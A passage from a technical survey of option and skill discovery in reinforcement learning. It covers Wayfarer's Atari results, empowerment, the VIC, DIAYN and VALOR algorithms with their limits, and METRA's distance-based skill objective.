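Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games whose demands on exploration or credit assignment had made them difficult for earlier agents. They used the same settings for every game, with five runs of 200 million frames each. On the human-normalised scale, 0 is the score of a random agent and 1 is a human reference score. Wayfarer had a median of 0.69, an interquartile mean of 0.65 and a mean of 0.54. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the runs.

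The table converts each agent's published average scores to this scale. Rainbow and IQN are earlier agents without options. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and collects experience from several copies of the game at once.

| Game | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.13 | 0.28 |
| Freeway | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
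| Pitfall! | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Private Eye | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Skiing | 0.19 | 0.10 | −1.01 | −0.99 |
| Solaris | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Surround | 1.15 | 0.93 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Venture | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.36 |
| **Mean** | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| **Median** | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

Wayfarer's advantage comes from the games Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. In Beam Rider it did much worse than every other agent in the table, and in Skiing it did worse than random play. The published scores for Rainbow and IQN come from somewhat easier conditions. Those agents had fewer irrelevant actions to choose from and could tell when they had lost a life, and the game did not randomly repeat their previous action. Wayfarer's lead over them may therefore be larger than it looks.

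Wayfarer differs from these agents in more than its options, so Lintunen and Machado also trained a version without options, after tuning its exploration noise separately. At 100 million frames, with three runs per game, learning options multiplied the median by 2.51, the interquartile mean by 1.44 and the mean by 1.21.

The median is unstable here because, with ten games, it is the average of the middle two, which for Wayfarer's full runs were Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. Options help most in games like these, so the median can rise a lot even if most other games hardly change. The 21% increase in the mean better indicates the effect across the whole set, though it comes from few runs.

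#### What the options contributed

Lintunen and Machado claim that the options improve exploration, speed up credit assignment, and transfer to new situations. They describe their evidence on individual options as anecdotal. In Private Eye, one option took about 600 primitive actions to lead the detective to a gun needed to solve the case. In Montezuma's Revenge, they tested two options learned when the agent had seen only the first room. With these options, the agent still used ropes and ladders and avoided skulls in rooms it had never visited.

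These examples show that the skill network can learn long, coherent behaviours from the screen without any task reward. But they are selected cases, and Lintunen and Machado switched off termination to inspect the behaviours used as evidence of exploration. During training, an option that lasts five steps on average would have to be chosen about 120 times in a row to cover 600 steps.

The evidence on credit assignment is less direct. One variant used options only for exploration and did not learn their values. It did worse than Wayfarer overall but was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore. However, it also explored differently, and when both versions explored in the same way, learning option values seemed to help only slightly.

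In Pitfall!, the agent learned useful movements without scoring well. A fifth of the way through training, it had one option that crossed a deadly puddle, another that jumped over holes and climbed back out if it fell in, and a third that travelled underground. Its average score was still about −3, and Lintunen and Machado know of no agent trained on a single stream of experience that has achieved a positive score in this game.

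The options also keep changing while the agent learns. Each update to the representation changes the intrinsic rewards, so an option that once led to a key may later do something else. The main network's estimate of that option's value is then outdated, and rules that allow or forbid particular options can become outdated too. Wayfarer addresses this by preserving useful behaviour in the values of primitive actions. In one run of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent strongly preferred options soon after it discovered a room and relied more on primitive actions as the room became familiar.

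## Skills learned by maximising mutual information

Eigenoptions use the connections between states to decide where an agent should go. An agent can also learn without a task reward by seeking behaviours whose results an observer can tell apart. Methods that do this use mutual information as the intrinsic reward and grew out of research on empowerment.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted to measure how good a situation is for an agent without referring to any particular task. One of their examples is the board game Othello, in which players generally do better if they keep many moves available. But counting moves can overstate an agent's control, since different actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the agent's actions as a transmitted message and its later sensor reading as the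 received signal. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S)

Here S is the sensor reading after n actions, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the action sequence at random. Empowerment is zero if nothing the agent does affects what it senses.

When actions have deterministic results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a large empty grid senses its position and can move in four directions or stay where it is. Away from the edges, the 25 possible sequences of two actions end in only 13 different cells, so the agent's two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. In a corner it can reach only six cells, so its empowerment is about 2.6 bits.

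Whether two actions have the same outcome depends on what the sensor registers. Turning a page with the left hand has the same outcome as turning it with the right if the sensor registers only the visible page, but not if it also registers the movement of the hands. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count.

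The maximising distribution over actions is used only to score the current state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that an empowerment-driven agent follows a different distribution when it acts. Such an agent moves towards states with high scores, from which it can reach more outcomes, so empowerment is also relevant to concerns about power-seeking.

### From action sequences to labels

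The original definition is open-loop, meaning the agent chooses a sequence of actions in advance and carries it out whatever happens. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) argue in *Variational Intrinsic Control* that this can badly underestimate an agent's control in an unpredictable world. A driver can cross a city safely by watching the road, but not by following a list of steering movements written in advance.

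They illustrate this with a grid in which a narrow corridor leads to an open square. The square has two kinds of cell, which alternate like the colours of a chessboard. In one kind only left and right moves are safe, and in the other only up and down. An unsafe move sends the agent to a corner where it is stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't observe its position soon loses track of which kind of cell it is in. Open-loop empowerment is therefore low in the square, and falls as the action sequences get longer. An agent that observes its position can cross the square safely and learn to reach many different places in it.

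Gregor and colleagues replaced the action sequence with a label z that selects an option. The option's policy, π(a | s, z), can respond to each new state. Starting in s₀, the agent draws a label, follows the corresponding policy and ends in a final state S. The quantity to maximise is

I(Z; S | s₀)

This requires the agent to learn the policies themselves, whereas empowerment takes the available action sequences as given.

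Duplicate labels do not raise the maximum mutual information. Suppose option 1 always leads to one state, and options 2 and 3 both always lead to another, so that the agent has only two distinct options. Choosing the three labels equally often gives about 0.92 bits. Choosing option 1 half the time gives the maximum of 1 bit, however the agent divides the other half between options 2 and 3.

Responding to the environment can greatly increase the number of states an agent can reliably reach. In a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms and random pushes, Gregor and colleagues estimated that an agent could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different states in 25 steps if it fixed its actions in advance (open-loop behaviour), and 45.9 if it chose them in response to what it observed (closed-loop behaviour).

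### The variational bound

Of the two ways of writing mutual information, H(S) − H(S | Z) requires an estimate of how likely each state is, which is difficult when states are camera images that almost never repeat. Some later methods estimate such probabilities anyway, including DADS, which learns to predict the states that each skill produces. Variational Intrinsic Control uses the other form, H(Z) − H(Z | S):

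I(Z; S) = H(Z) + E[ log p(z | s) ]

The entropy of the label is easy to calculate because the designer or the agent chooses its distribution. The difficult part is p(z | s), the probability that label z was in use given that the agent reached s. Calculating it exactly requires knowing how often every skill leads to s.

The solution is to train a model, q(z | s), to approximate this probability. The model is called the discriminator. Adding and subtracting log q gives

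I(Z; S) = H(Z) + E[ log q(z | s) ] + E[ log p(z | s) − log q(z | s) ]

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the discriminator's. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. Dropping it therefore leaves a lower bound, and since H(Z) = −E[log p(z)],

I(Z; S) ≥ E[ log q(z | s) − log p(z) ]

The expression in the brackets becomes the intrinsic reward:

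r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

As an example, suppose an agent has four equally likely skills and an environment has four rooms. If each skill always ends in a different room, the final room identifies the label and the mutual information is 2 bits, the most that four labels allow. Now suppose each skill ends in its own room with probability 0.85 and in each of the other three with probability 0.05. The remaining uncertainty about the label is

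−0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.85 bits

so the mutual information is about 1.15 bits.

A correct discriminator gives probability 0.85 to the skill that belongs to the observed room. The table shows how the bound changes if the discriminator gives that skill a different probability and divides the rest equally among the other three skills.

| Probability for the skill that belongs to the room | Lower bound, in bits |
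|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1.06 |
| 0.85 | 1.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 |

The bound equals the true mutual information only when the discriminator's probabilities are correct. Underconfidence lowers the bound, and so does overconfidence, because rare mistakes then incur a large penalty.

Programs usually use natural logarithms, which measure information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With the correct discriminator, a skill that ends in its own room earns log 0.85 − log 0.25, or about 1.22 nats. If it ends in another room, it earns log 0.05 − log 0.25, or about −1.61 nats. The average is about 0.80 nats, or 1.15 bits.

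### The training loop

The agent and discriminator learn together by repeating these steps:

1. Draw a label z from p(z), usually with equal probability for every label.
2. Run the policy π(a | s, z) with that label and record the states.
3. Use the discriminator to calculate the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z).
4. Update the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm to increase this reward.
5. Update the discriminator to give the label it should have recognised a higher probability.

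Step 5 is ordinary classification. Nobody has to annotate the data, because the correct label is the one the program drew in step 1.

At first, the policy behaves much the same whatever the label, so the discriminator can do no better than chance and the reward is close to zero. Small accidental differences between skills then grow. Suppose skill 2 ends in the north-east room 40% of the time, and each of the other three skills ends there 20% of the time. Once the discriminator has learned this, skill 2 receives a reward of log 0.40 − log 0.25, or 0.47 nats, for ending in that room, while each of the others receives −0.22 nats. Training therefore makes skill 2 end there more often and the others less often, which makes the discriminator's task easier in the next round.

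The labels have no meaning before training, and the reward doesn't determine which label goes with which room. A second training run might produce the same four behaviours with the labels rearranged.

The two updates increase the same lower bound. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes training as a cooperative game, and argues that this avoids many of the instabilities that arise when two networks have opposing objectives. Neural networks still aren't guaranteed to find the best set of skills, and the policy has to learn from a reward that changes whenever the discriminator does.

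Even when all labels are equally likely and log p(z) is a constant, subtracting it matters if the agent can end an episode early. Since log q is never positive, an agent rewarded with log q alone would do best to stop as soon as possible. Subtracting log p(z) makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator gives the correct label more than its initial probability, so the agent gains by continuing. Eysenbach and colleagues write that this makes the reward always non-negative, but that holds only if the discriminator does at least as well as chance in every state the agent visits. In the four-room example, the agent still receives a reward of −1.61 nats for ending in the wrong room.

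### What the discriminator receives

Variational Intrinsic Control, DIAYN (from *Diversity is All You Need*) and VALOR all use this loop. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced VALOR, short for Variational Autoencoding Learning of Options by Reinforcement. The three differ mainly in which part of the agent's experience the discriminator uses to infer the label.

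| | Variational Intrinsic Control | DIAYN | VALOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's input | Final state, sometimes with the start state | Each state separately | Changes between 11 observations spread over the trajectory |
| When the reward arrives | At the end | At every step | At the end |
| Distribution of labels | Learned or fixed | Fixed and uniform | Uniform, over a number of labels that can grow |
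| Differences it can reward | Where the agent ends up | Which states the agent spends time in | How the agent moves |

Suppose one skill walks clockwise around a room and another walks anticlockwise, and both finish where they started. If the state contains only the agent's position, the final state gives no information about the label. No single state along the way does either, because both skills visit the same places equally often. The order of the states identifies the label, so only VALOR can reward the difference. If the state also includes the agent's velocity, DIAYN can reward it too.

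None of the three discriminators receives the agent's actions. Otherwise, as Achiam and colleagues explain, the agent could signal its label through its choice of actions without changing anything in the environment. VALOR's discriminator receives only changes between observations, so it can't distinguish two skills that stand still in different poses, which encourages the agent to move.

DIAYN allows different skills to visit some of the same states. In one experiment, every skill started in a hallway that led to a large room. The skills overlapped in the hallway, where they received little reward, because going through it let them spread out in the room and receive more reward later.

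#### Random actions

DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. Its objective is

I(Z; S) + α H(A | S, Z)

where the second term is the entropy of the skill's actions and α is 0.1 in most experiments. A skill that acts randomly near states belonging to another skill will sometimes stray into them and become harder to identify. The entropy term therefore pushes skills apart. In a test with a moving point, a small α produced skills that travelled far in different directions but left large areas unexplored. A larger value increased the variety of states, until the skills became too random to tell apart.

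For two skills on a square grid, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that dividing the cells evenly between the skills maximises the mutual information. An even division is not exactly optimal once the entropy term is added, but it gets closer to optimal as the grid grows. The two terms conflict only along the border between the skills' regions, so DIAYN tends to favour short borders. A doorway is a short border, so skills may divide at the same bottlenecks that other methods use as subgoals.

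#### Which labels to practise

Variational Intrinsic Control lets the agent learn how often to choose each label, which can reduce the number of skills. In the version Eysenbach and colleagues tested, the probability of a label is proportional to exp(ℓ(z)), where ℓ(z) is the average of log q(z | s) for that skill. If ℓ is −0.1 for one skill and −1.4 for three others, the agent chooses that skill 55% of the time and each of the others 15%. The skill that is already easiest to recognise gets the most practice, and the others fall further behind.

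Learning the probabilities of 50 skill labels reduced the effective number of skills about tenfold. DIAYN avoids this by keeping the labels equally likely. However, Gregor and colleagues also proposed a fixed distribution and used one in their first grid experiment, so the comparison is weaker evidence against their earlier method than it appears.

VALOR keeps the labels equally likely but adds more of them as training progresses. Achiam and colleagues found that all three algorithms had difficulty learning many skills from the start. They therefore began with a few labels and increased the number, K, to 1.5K + 1, rounded down, whenever the discriminator gave the correct label a probability of about 0.86. Starting from eight, K would rise to 13, 20, 31 and 47 before reaching a limit of 64. This made training faster and more stable for most combinations of algorithm and environment, but did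 not consistently make the behaviours more diverse.

### What the first experiments found

Gregor and colleagues first trained 30 options on a grid where random pushes sometimes moved the agent. Each option had a 5% chance of stopping at each step. The options learned to navigate to different small areas, as they should under this objective.

The algorithm worked with linear function approximation and a small number of options but failed with neural networks. Training succeeded again when the reward was held fixed for a while as the policy learned, and then the policy was held fixed while the reward was updated. The reward also discouraged exploration, because the discriminator could not yet recognise the right option in a new state. This is one reason many skill discovery methods leave gaps in coverage.

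"Variational Intrinsic Control" also introduces a second algorithm, which has no explicit skill labels and is meant to be easier to train. At each step, one network chooses an action, and another is trained to infer that action from the final observation. The agent receives more reward when its actions lead to final observations that the second network can tell apart.

On a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, this agent achieved 6.0 nats of mutual information with 25-step trajectories, equivalent to reliably reaching about 403 states. Its trajectories often passed through the narrow doorways, which random walks of that length rarely do. On a six-by-six grid with three movable blocks, the agent learned to push the blocks and achieved 7.1 nats, equivalent to reliably reaching about 1,200 states.

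Another test used images of pairs of handwritten digits. The agent could change the digits, but not which handwritten example of each it received. It could control 100 combinations among billions of possible images, and it achieved 4.6 nats, or about 99.5 states. This suggests that the objective can lead an agent to ignore variation it can't influence, at least when the controllable part of the environment is small.

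#### Simulated robots

Eysenbach and colleagues applied DIAYN to simulated robots. A two-legged half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along curved paths.

Some hopper and half cheetah skills scored well on the standard task of moving forward, although the agent had never received that task's reward. But none of the ant's skills made it run straight ahead, and none scored more than about 1,000, which is roughly what an ant can get by doing nothing.

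Achiam and colleagues compared the three algorithms using the same reinforcement learning method and 64 labels. All three learned to move several simulated robots at different speeds and in different directions, with similar results overall. DIAYN learned faster because it received a reward at every step, but it was somewhat more likely to learn to reach a pose and hold it. Robots using DIAYN skills also travelled less than in the original experiments, possibly because the learning method was different. Achiam and colleagues caution that their evaluation was partly subjective, since there is no agreed measure of how interesting a set of behaviours is.

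"Variational Option Discovery Algorithms" also tested VALOR on more complex bodies. A simulated hand learned some natural gestures, such as pointing and bringing the thumb and forefinger together, along with poses that would be painful for a person. A humanoid with 35 action dimensions did much worse. After 15,000 rounds of training, it had learned only about 40 behaviours, none of which resembled ordinary crawling or walking.

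### Distinct skills may be useless

Mutual information does not measure usefulness, so a set of useless skills can achieve the highest possible score. If a robot learns to hold 50 different poses and the discriminator recognises all of them, the robot receives a reward of log 50, or about 3.9 nats, at every step, which is also the most it could receive for learning 50 different ways of running.

In *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022) tried to reproduce DIAYN with the original settings. They succeeded on the hopper and two simpler tasks, but none of the 50 skills learned on the half cheetah made it travel. In many of them, the cheetah held a fixed pose for the whole episode, sometimes lying on its back, and the discriminator still identified the skill successfully.

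Their explanation is that an episode ends when the hopper falls over but continues when the half cheetah does. If the hopper falls quickly, its skills reach too few states to be told apart, so they have to learn to stay upright. The half cheetah's skills can be told apart by the positions it falls into. This would mean that part of the hopper's success came from a rule the designer had written into the environment. It doesn't explain why Eysenbach and colleagues obtained running skills on the half cheetah, so a difference between the implementations may also matter.

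Achiam and colleagues give a more general reason for the humanoid's failure. The movements that people consider natural are a tiny fraction of those a complex body can make, and the mutual information objective does not reward them more than other movements.

*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding examples. The method keeps DIAYN's reward but first trains the discriminator on 20 recorded human motions. The discriminator learns to represent all states from the same motion by one direction in an abstract space, and these directions serve as labels. Given such a label, a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions receives the highest reward when its state resembles the recorded motion. Labels between the recorded directions produce variations on those motions. The agent learned to walk, run, sidestep and punch, but the method needs recordings,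 which the original unsupervised methods did not.

### How a skill differs from an option

Of the three algorithms, Variational Intrinsic Control is closest to the original idea of an option. The probability of choosing an option can depend on the current state, the option's policy can include an action that ends it, and the next option can begin where the last one ended. DIAYN and VALOR draw a skill label independently of the state and run that skill for the whole episode, so the agent learns only the policies.

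Such a skill can in principle start in any state, but it is trained only in states that it reaches from the start of an episode. If an agent switches skills partway through a task, the second skill may start in a state it never encountered in training. For example, a skill that learned to run from a standing start may be unable to recover from the end of a backflip.

Božić and colleagues argue that never switching skills also removes a useful source of feedback. A robot lying on its back can do few distinguishable things next. If the agent had to choose several skills in the same episode, the later ones would earn little reward, which would discourage it from getting stuck. They did not test whether this would have fixed the half cheetah's behaviour.

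### Using the skills for a task

After unsupervised training, the simplest way to use the learned skills on a task is to try them all and keep the one that earns the most reward. The agent can then continue training that skill with the task reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues found that starting with a learned skill's network was faster than starting with a randomly initialised one on the half cheetah, hopper and ant. Their comparison leaves out the experience used to learn the skills, on the assumption that it is freely available or that many tasks will use the same skills. This is reasonable if the agent can practise easily and a person must judge the reward, but the comparison does not show that the agent needs less experience overall.

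Another approach is to train a policy over skills. At each decision it chooses a label, and the corresponding skill runs for k steps. If the skills remain fixed, each is a semi-Markov option, and the policy over them acts in an SMDP. Eysenbach and colleagues used k = 10 for a half cheetah jumping over hurdles and k = 100 for an ant visiting five points in order. With k = 100, an episode of 1,000 steps requires ten decisions.

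On both tasks, the agent with DIAYN skills outperformed three learning algorithms without a hierarchy. Achiam and colleagues ran a more controlled test in which an ant had to get around obstacles in a maze to reach a goal. They compared a fixed set of VALOR skills with a hierarchy of the same design trained from scratch, a hierarchy whose lower level was a fixed random network, and a policy without a hierarchy. The hierarchy with the random network did poorly, but the other three learned at similar rates. The VALOR skills were therefore good enough to solve the task but gave the agent no advantage, even though Achiam and colleagues had chosen a particularly good set. The maze may have been too easy to show a benefit, since the policy without a hierarchy did just as well.

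An agent that has a demonstration but no reward can use the discriminator to choose a skill. For each label z, the agent multiplies q(z | s) over the demonstrated states, then runs the skill with the highest product. On the half cheetah, the agent imitated standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but failed to imitate a handstand. In a larger test with 600 demonstrations on simpler tasks, higher discriminator scores were associated with closer imitations, so a low score was some indication, before the agent acted, that the imitation would fail. However, the demonstrations came from other runs of DIAYN, so they were probably easier to match than a person's would be.

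A designer who knows something about the future tasks can also influence which skills the agent learns. For the ant that had to visit five points, Eysenbach and colleagues trained another set of skills with a discriminator that received only the position of the ant's centre of mass. The discriminator could no longer distinguish skills by pose alone, so the skills had to differ in where they took the ant. This improved performance on the navigation task.

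## Which behaviours skill discovery finds and which it misses

When the discriminator's only input is the ant's position, skills learn to take the ant to different places, but those places need not be far apart. Mutual information does not depend on distance, so four skills that keep the ant still at points one centimetre apart can score the same 2 bits as four that take it to different rooms, provided the position sensor is accurate enough to tell the points apart. In that case, learning to walk earns the agent no extra reward.

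*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) argues that skill discovery methods based on mutual information often learn simple, static behaviours, and attributes this to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence used to define mutual information.

In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained ten skills with each of several methods in a two-dimensional maze. After 250,000 steps, the paths of the DIAYN and DADS skills were easy to tell apart, but none reached the right side of the maze. CIC, which combines mutual information with an exploration bonus, covered the whole maze, but its skills' paths were tangled.

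### Why the agent avoids new states

The learned reward also keeps skills near states the agent has already visited. In the earlier example with four skills, the agent received 1.22 nats in a room where the discriminator recognised the skill. The discriminator has no data for a state that no skill has visited. If it gives every label a probability of 0.25 there, the reward is zero, and if it gives a wrong label a high probability, the reward is negative.

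If the agent receives a reward at every step, as in DIAYN, it earns about 12 nats less by spending ten steps in new states than by staying where the discriminator can identify its skill. The new states could become just as rewarding once the discriminator has learned which skill goes there, but until then the agent would have to keep returning for less reward. Gregor and colleagues had already noticed this effect in their first experiments.

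One remedy is a separate bonus for exploration. Park and colleagues cite EDL (Víctor Campos and colleagues) and DISDAIN (DJ Strouse and colleagues) as examples, but doubt that such methods work in complex environments, where an agent can't visit every state. A robot rewarded for novelty can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without leaving its starting area.

### How many different skills the objective allows

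Even with a perfect discriminator and unlimited experience, an agent that maximises mutual information would miss some useful behaviours. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove this by representing each policy as a point. The point has one coordinate per state, which gives the discounted share of time that the policy spends there:

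ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ over t of γᵗ × Pr(the agent is in s at time t)

The coordinates add up to 1. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy's value is Σ ρ(s) r(s), up to a constant factor. So two policies with the same point have the same value under every such reward.

If an agent can achieve two points, it can also achieve every point on the line between them, for example by tossing a biased coin at the start of each episode to decide which policy to follow. The achievable points therefore form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Every reward that depends on the state is maximized at some corner, and each corner is optimal for at least one such reward. A set of skills that included every corner would contain an optimal policy for any such reward.

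Mutual information is the average divergence between the skills' points and their average:

I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) KL(ρ_z ‖ ρ_average)

To maximise the mutual information between skills and states, the agent should use only the policies whose state distributions diverge most from the average. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that these policies lie at corners of the set of achievable state distributions and that all of them diverge from the average by the same amount.

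As an example, suppose an agent presses one of three buttons at every step, and the button alone determines the probability of each room it might enter next. Ignoring the room where it starts, an agent that always presses the same button divides its time as follows:

| | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Button 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Button 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

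All three policies are corners. The mutual information is highest with two equally likely skills, one for button 1 and one for button 2. Their average distribution is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and each skill diverges from it by 0.45 bits, while the policy for button 3 diverges by only 0.06 bits. Adding that policy as a third equally likely skill would reduce the mutual information from 0.45 to 0.31 bits.

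But pressing button 3 is the best policy if the reward is in room C. An agent that can choose only between its two skills spends 10% of its time there, when it could spend 20%. Extra labels don't help, because they would only duplicate the first two skills.

In general, the objective yields at most as many distinct skills as there are states. The average point has |S| − 1 free coordinates, and the common divergence is one more unknown, which makes |S| in total. Each skill adds one equation, because its divergence from the average must equal the common value. |S| skills therefore determine all the unknowns, and another corner could satisfy its own equation only by coincidence, which the bound assumes does not happen.

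There can be as many as |A| raised to the power |S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. With 100 states and four actions, there could be up to about 10⁶⁰ corners, but the agent would learn at most 100 distinct skills. Also giving the discriminator the actions raises the limit to |S| × |A| skills, but the additional skills may not reach any more corners. In an example with six corners, Eysenbach and colleagues found that both versions of the objective covered three of them.

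These results assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent acts forever with a discounted reward;
- the reward depends only on the state (a reward for actions can be handled by including the previous action in the state);
- the objective uses single states rather than whole trajectories;
- the algorithm finds the exact maximum, can give each policy any probability, and can use separate parameters for every skill.

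In practice, one neural network usually represents all the skills and may be unable to produce some points in the polytope. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open whether such networks learn fewer distinct skills.

The limit on the number of skills is unlikely to explain why DIAYN's robots stand still, because a simulated robot has far more distinguishable states than the 50 or so labels a designer usually provides. A skill that is optimal for some reward is also not necessarily useful, since standing still is optimal if the reward is for holding a particular pose.

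### The best starting point for an unknown reward

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a result in favour of mutual information. Suppose that after the agent has learned its skills, an adversary picks the reward that is hardest for it to adapt to. The agent starts from a point ρ and moves to a new point ρ\*, at a cost of

[ best achievable reward − reward at ρ\* ] + KL(ρ\* ‖ ρ)

The first part is the regret that remains after adapting, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The agent chooses ρ\* to minimise the total. The starting point with the lowest worst-case total is the average of the skills that maximise mutual information. To start from this average, the agent samples one of its skills with the learned probabilities and runs it.

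The proof first finds the best response to a given reward. This is to make each state's share proportional to ρ(s) exp(r(s)). If the adversary wants to make some target point ρ⁺ optimal, the most costly reward is, up to a constant,

r(s) = log ρ⁺(s) − log ρ(s)

This reward is high in states that the target policy visits much more often than the starting policy does. The total penalty then equals KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ), where ρ⁺ and ρ are the state distributions of the target and starting policies. The best starting distribution is therefore the one that minimises the largest such divergence over all target policies. A classic theorem in information theory shows that maximising mutual information produces exactly this distribution.

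In the three-button example, an agent that starts from the average of the two skills has a worst-case penalty of 0.31 nats. If it starts by always pressing button 1 instead, the penalty can be 1.46 nats when the adversary picks a reward that favours button 2.

This result also assumes that the agent adapts in one exact step through the space of state distributions, and that the KL divergence measures the full difficulty of doing so. This ignores how the agent collects data and how it finds policy parameters that produce the new distribution, which are the hard parts of learning a task. The guarantee also concerns the worst possible reward, so another starting point may be better for the tasks people actually choose. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their model of adaptation is idealised. The theorem doesn't show that picking one learned skill and fine-tuning it is a good way to learn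 a task.

### Rewarding distance

Mutual information is the KL divergence between the distribution of actual pairs of states and skill labels and the distribution of pairs with the labels shuffled. In METRA, Park and colleagues propose maximising the Wasserstein distance between these distributions instead, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Skills that end in different rooms therefore score higher than skills that end a centimetre apart.

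The Wasserstein distance is hard to calculate directly, but it can also be written as

max over f of E[ f(s, z) for actual pairs ] − E[ f(s, z) for shuffled pairs ]

where f may not change by more than the distance between its inputs. METRA simplifies this in four steps:

1. It considers only the final state of each trajectory.
2. It restricts f to the form φ(s) · z. Here z is a label vector, φ is a neural network that turns each state into a vector of the same length, and the dot multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results.
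3. It uses labels that average to zero, which makes the term for shuffled pairs vanish and leaves E[φ(s_T) · z], where s_T is the final state.
4. It subtracts φ(s₀) · z, where s₀ is the initial state. This doesn't change the expected value, because the initial state doesn't depend on the label.

The result is a sum in which all the intermediate states cancel:

[φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)] · z = [φ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] · z + [φ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] · z + …

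Each term depends on a single step, so the agent can use it as an intrinsic reward:

r = [φ(s′) − φ(s)] · z

Without a further constraint, the network could increase the reward just by scaling up φ. METRA therefore requires φ(s) and φ(s′) to be at most 1 apart whenever s and s′ are one time step apart. The φ values of states k steps apart can then differ by at most k.

For example, suppose the label is a vector of length 1 that points east, and each step of walking changes φ by 1 in the direction of travel. The table shows the total reward over 50 steps.

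| Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 |
| Walk east | 50 |
| Walk at 60° to east | 25 |
| Walk 25 steps east, then back | 0 |
| Walk west | −50 |

The gains and losses cancel exactly only without discounting. With γ = 0.99, the trip out and back earns about 4.9, while walking east earns 39.5. The round trip's total is positive because its gains come before its losses and so are discounted less.

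The reward, like an eigenoption's, is the change in a function's value from one state to the next. Park and colleagues suspect a deeper connection with the graph Laplacian but have not found a formal one.

#### Which distance to use

Two earlier methods, LSD and CSD, also reward movement in a learned space. Park and colleagues show that both maximise the same simplified Wasserstein objective, but measure how far apart states are by Euclidean distance or a scaled version of it. This works if the state is a short list of positions and angles, but not if it is a camera image, because turning on the spot can change almost every pixel while a step towards a distant wall changes very few.

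METRA uses temporal distance, the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one state to another. This distance doesn't depend on how the state is represented, so METRA can work with images. The distance also determines what the agent learns first. An ant can get from one leg pose to another in a few steps, but it may need hundreds to cross a large floor. If φ has only two dimensions, it should represent the ant's position and ignore most of its poses. The skills then make the ant run in different directions, and the agent has no incentive to learn a wide range of gestures.

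Once the agent has learned φ, it can try to reach a goal g without further training by choosing the label that points from φ(s) to φ(g).

The method also gives little weight to changes that are quick to make but hard to undo. Suppose an agent can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 30 steps to climb back. The distance between two vectors is the same in both directions, so φ can place the top and bottom of the ledge at most 1 apart, even if climbing back is impossible. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too restrictive where movement is highly asymmetric, and suggest replacing the Euclidean distance between the vectors with one that can differ by direction.

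Temporal distance also doesn't distinguish a distant hazard from a distant destination. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) argue in *COLLIE* that uniform exploration often leads to useless or harmful skills, so they use human feedback to guide discovery.

#### What METRA found

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. The agent received joint angles and positions in the ant and half-cheetah environments, and only camera images in the four-legged robot, humanoid and kitchen environments. The researchers measured how much ground the skills covered or, in the kitchen, how many of six tasks the skills happened to complete.

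METRA had the best coverage in most environments. It was the only method that learned to move the four-legged robot or the humanoid in different directions. LSD learned to make the ant and half cheetah travel but failed with image inputs, as expected from the argument about Euclidean distance. DIAYN, DADS and CIC left large areas unexplored, and methods that rewarded only novelty mostly produced chaotic movements.

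Park and colleagues then froze the skills and trained a controller to choose among them for five tasks. METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results over four runs per task. In a separate test, METRA beat LEXA, a leading method for unsupervised goal-reaching, on all five tasks.

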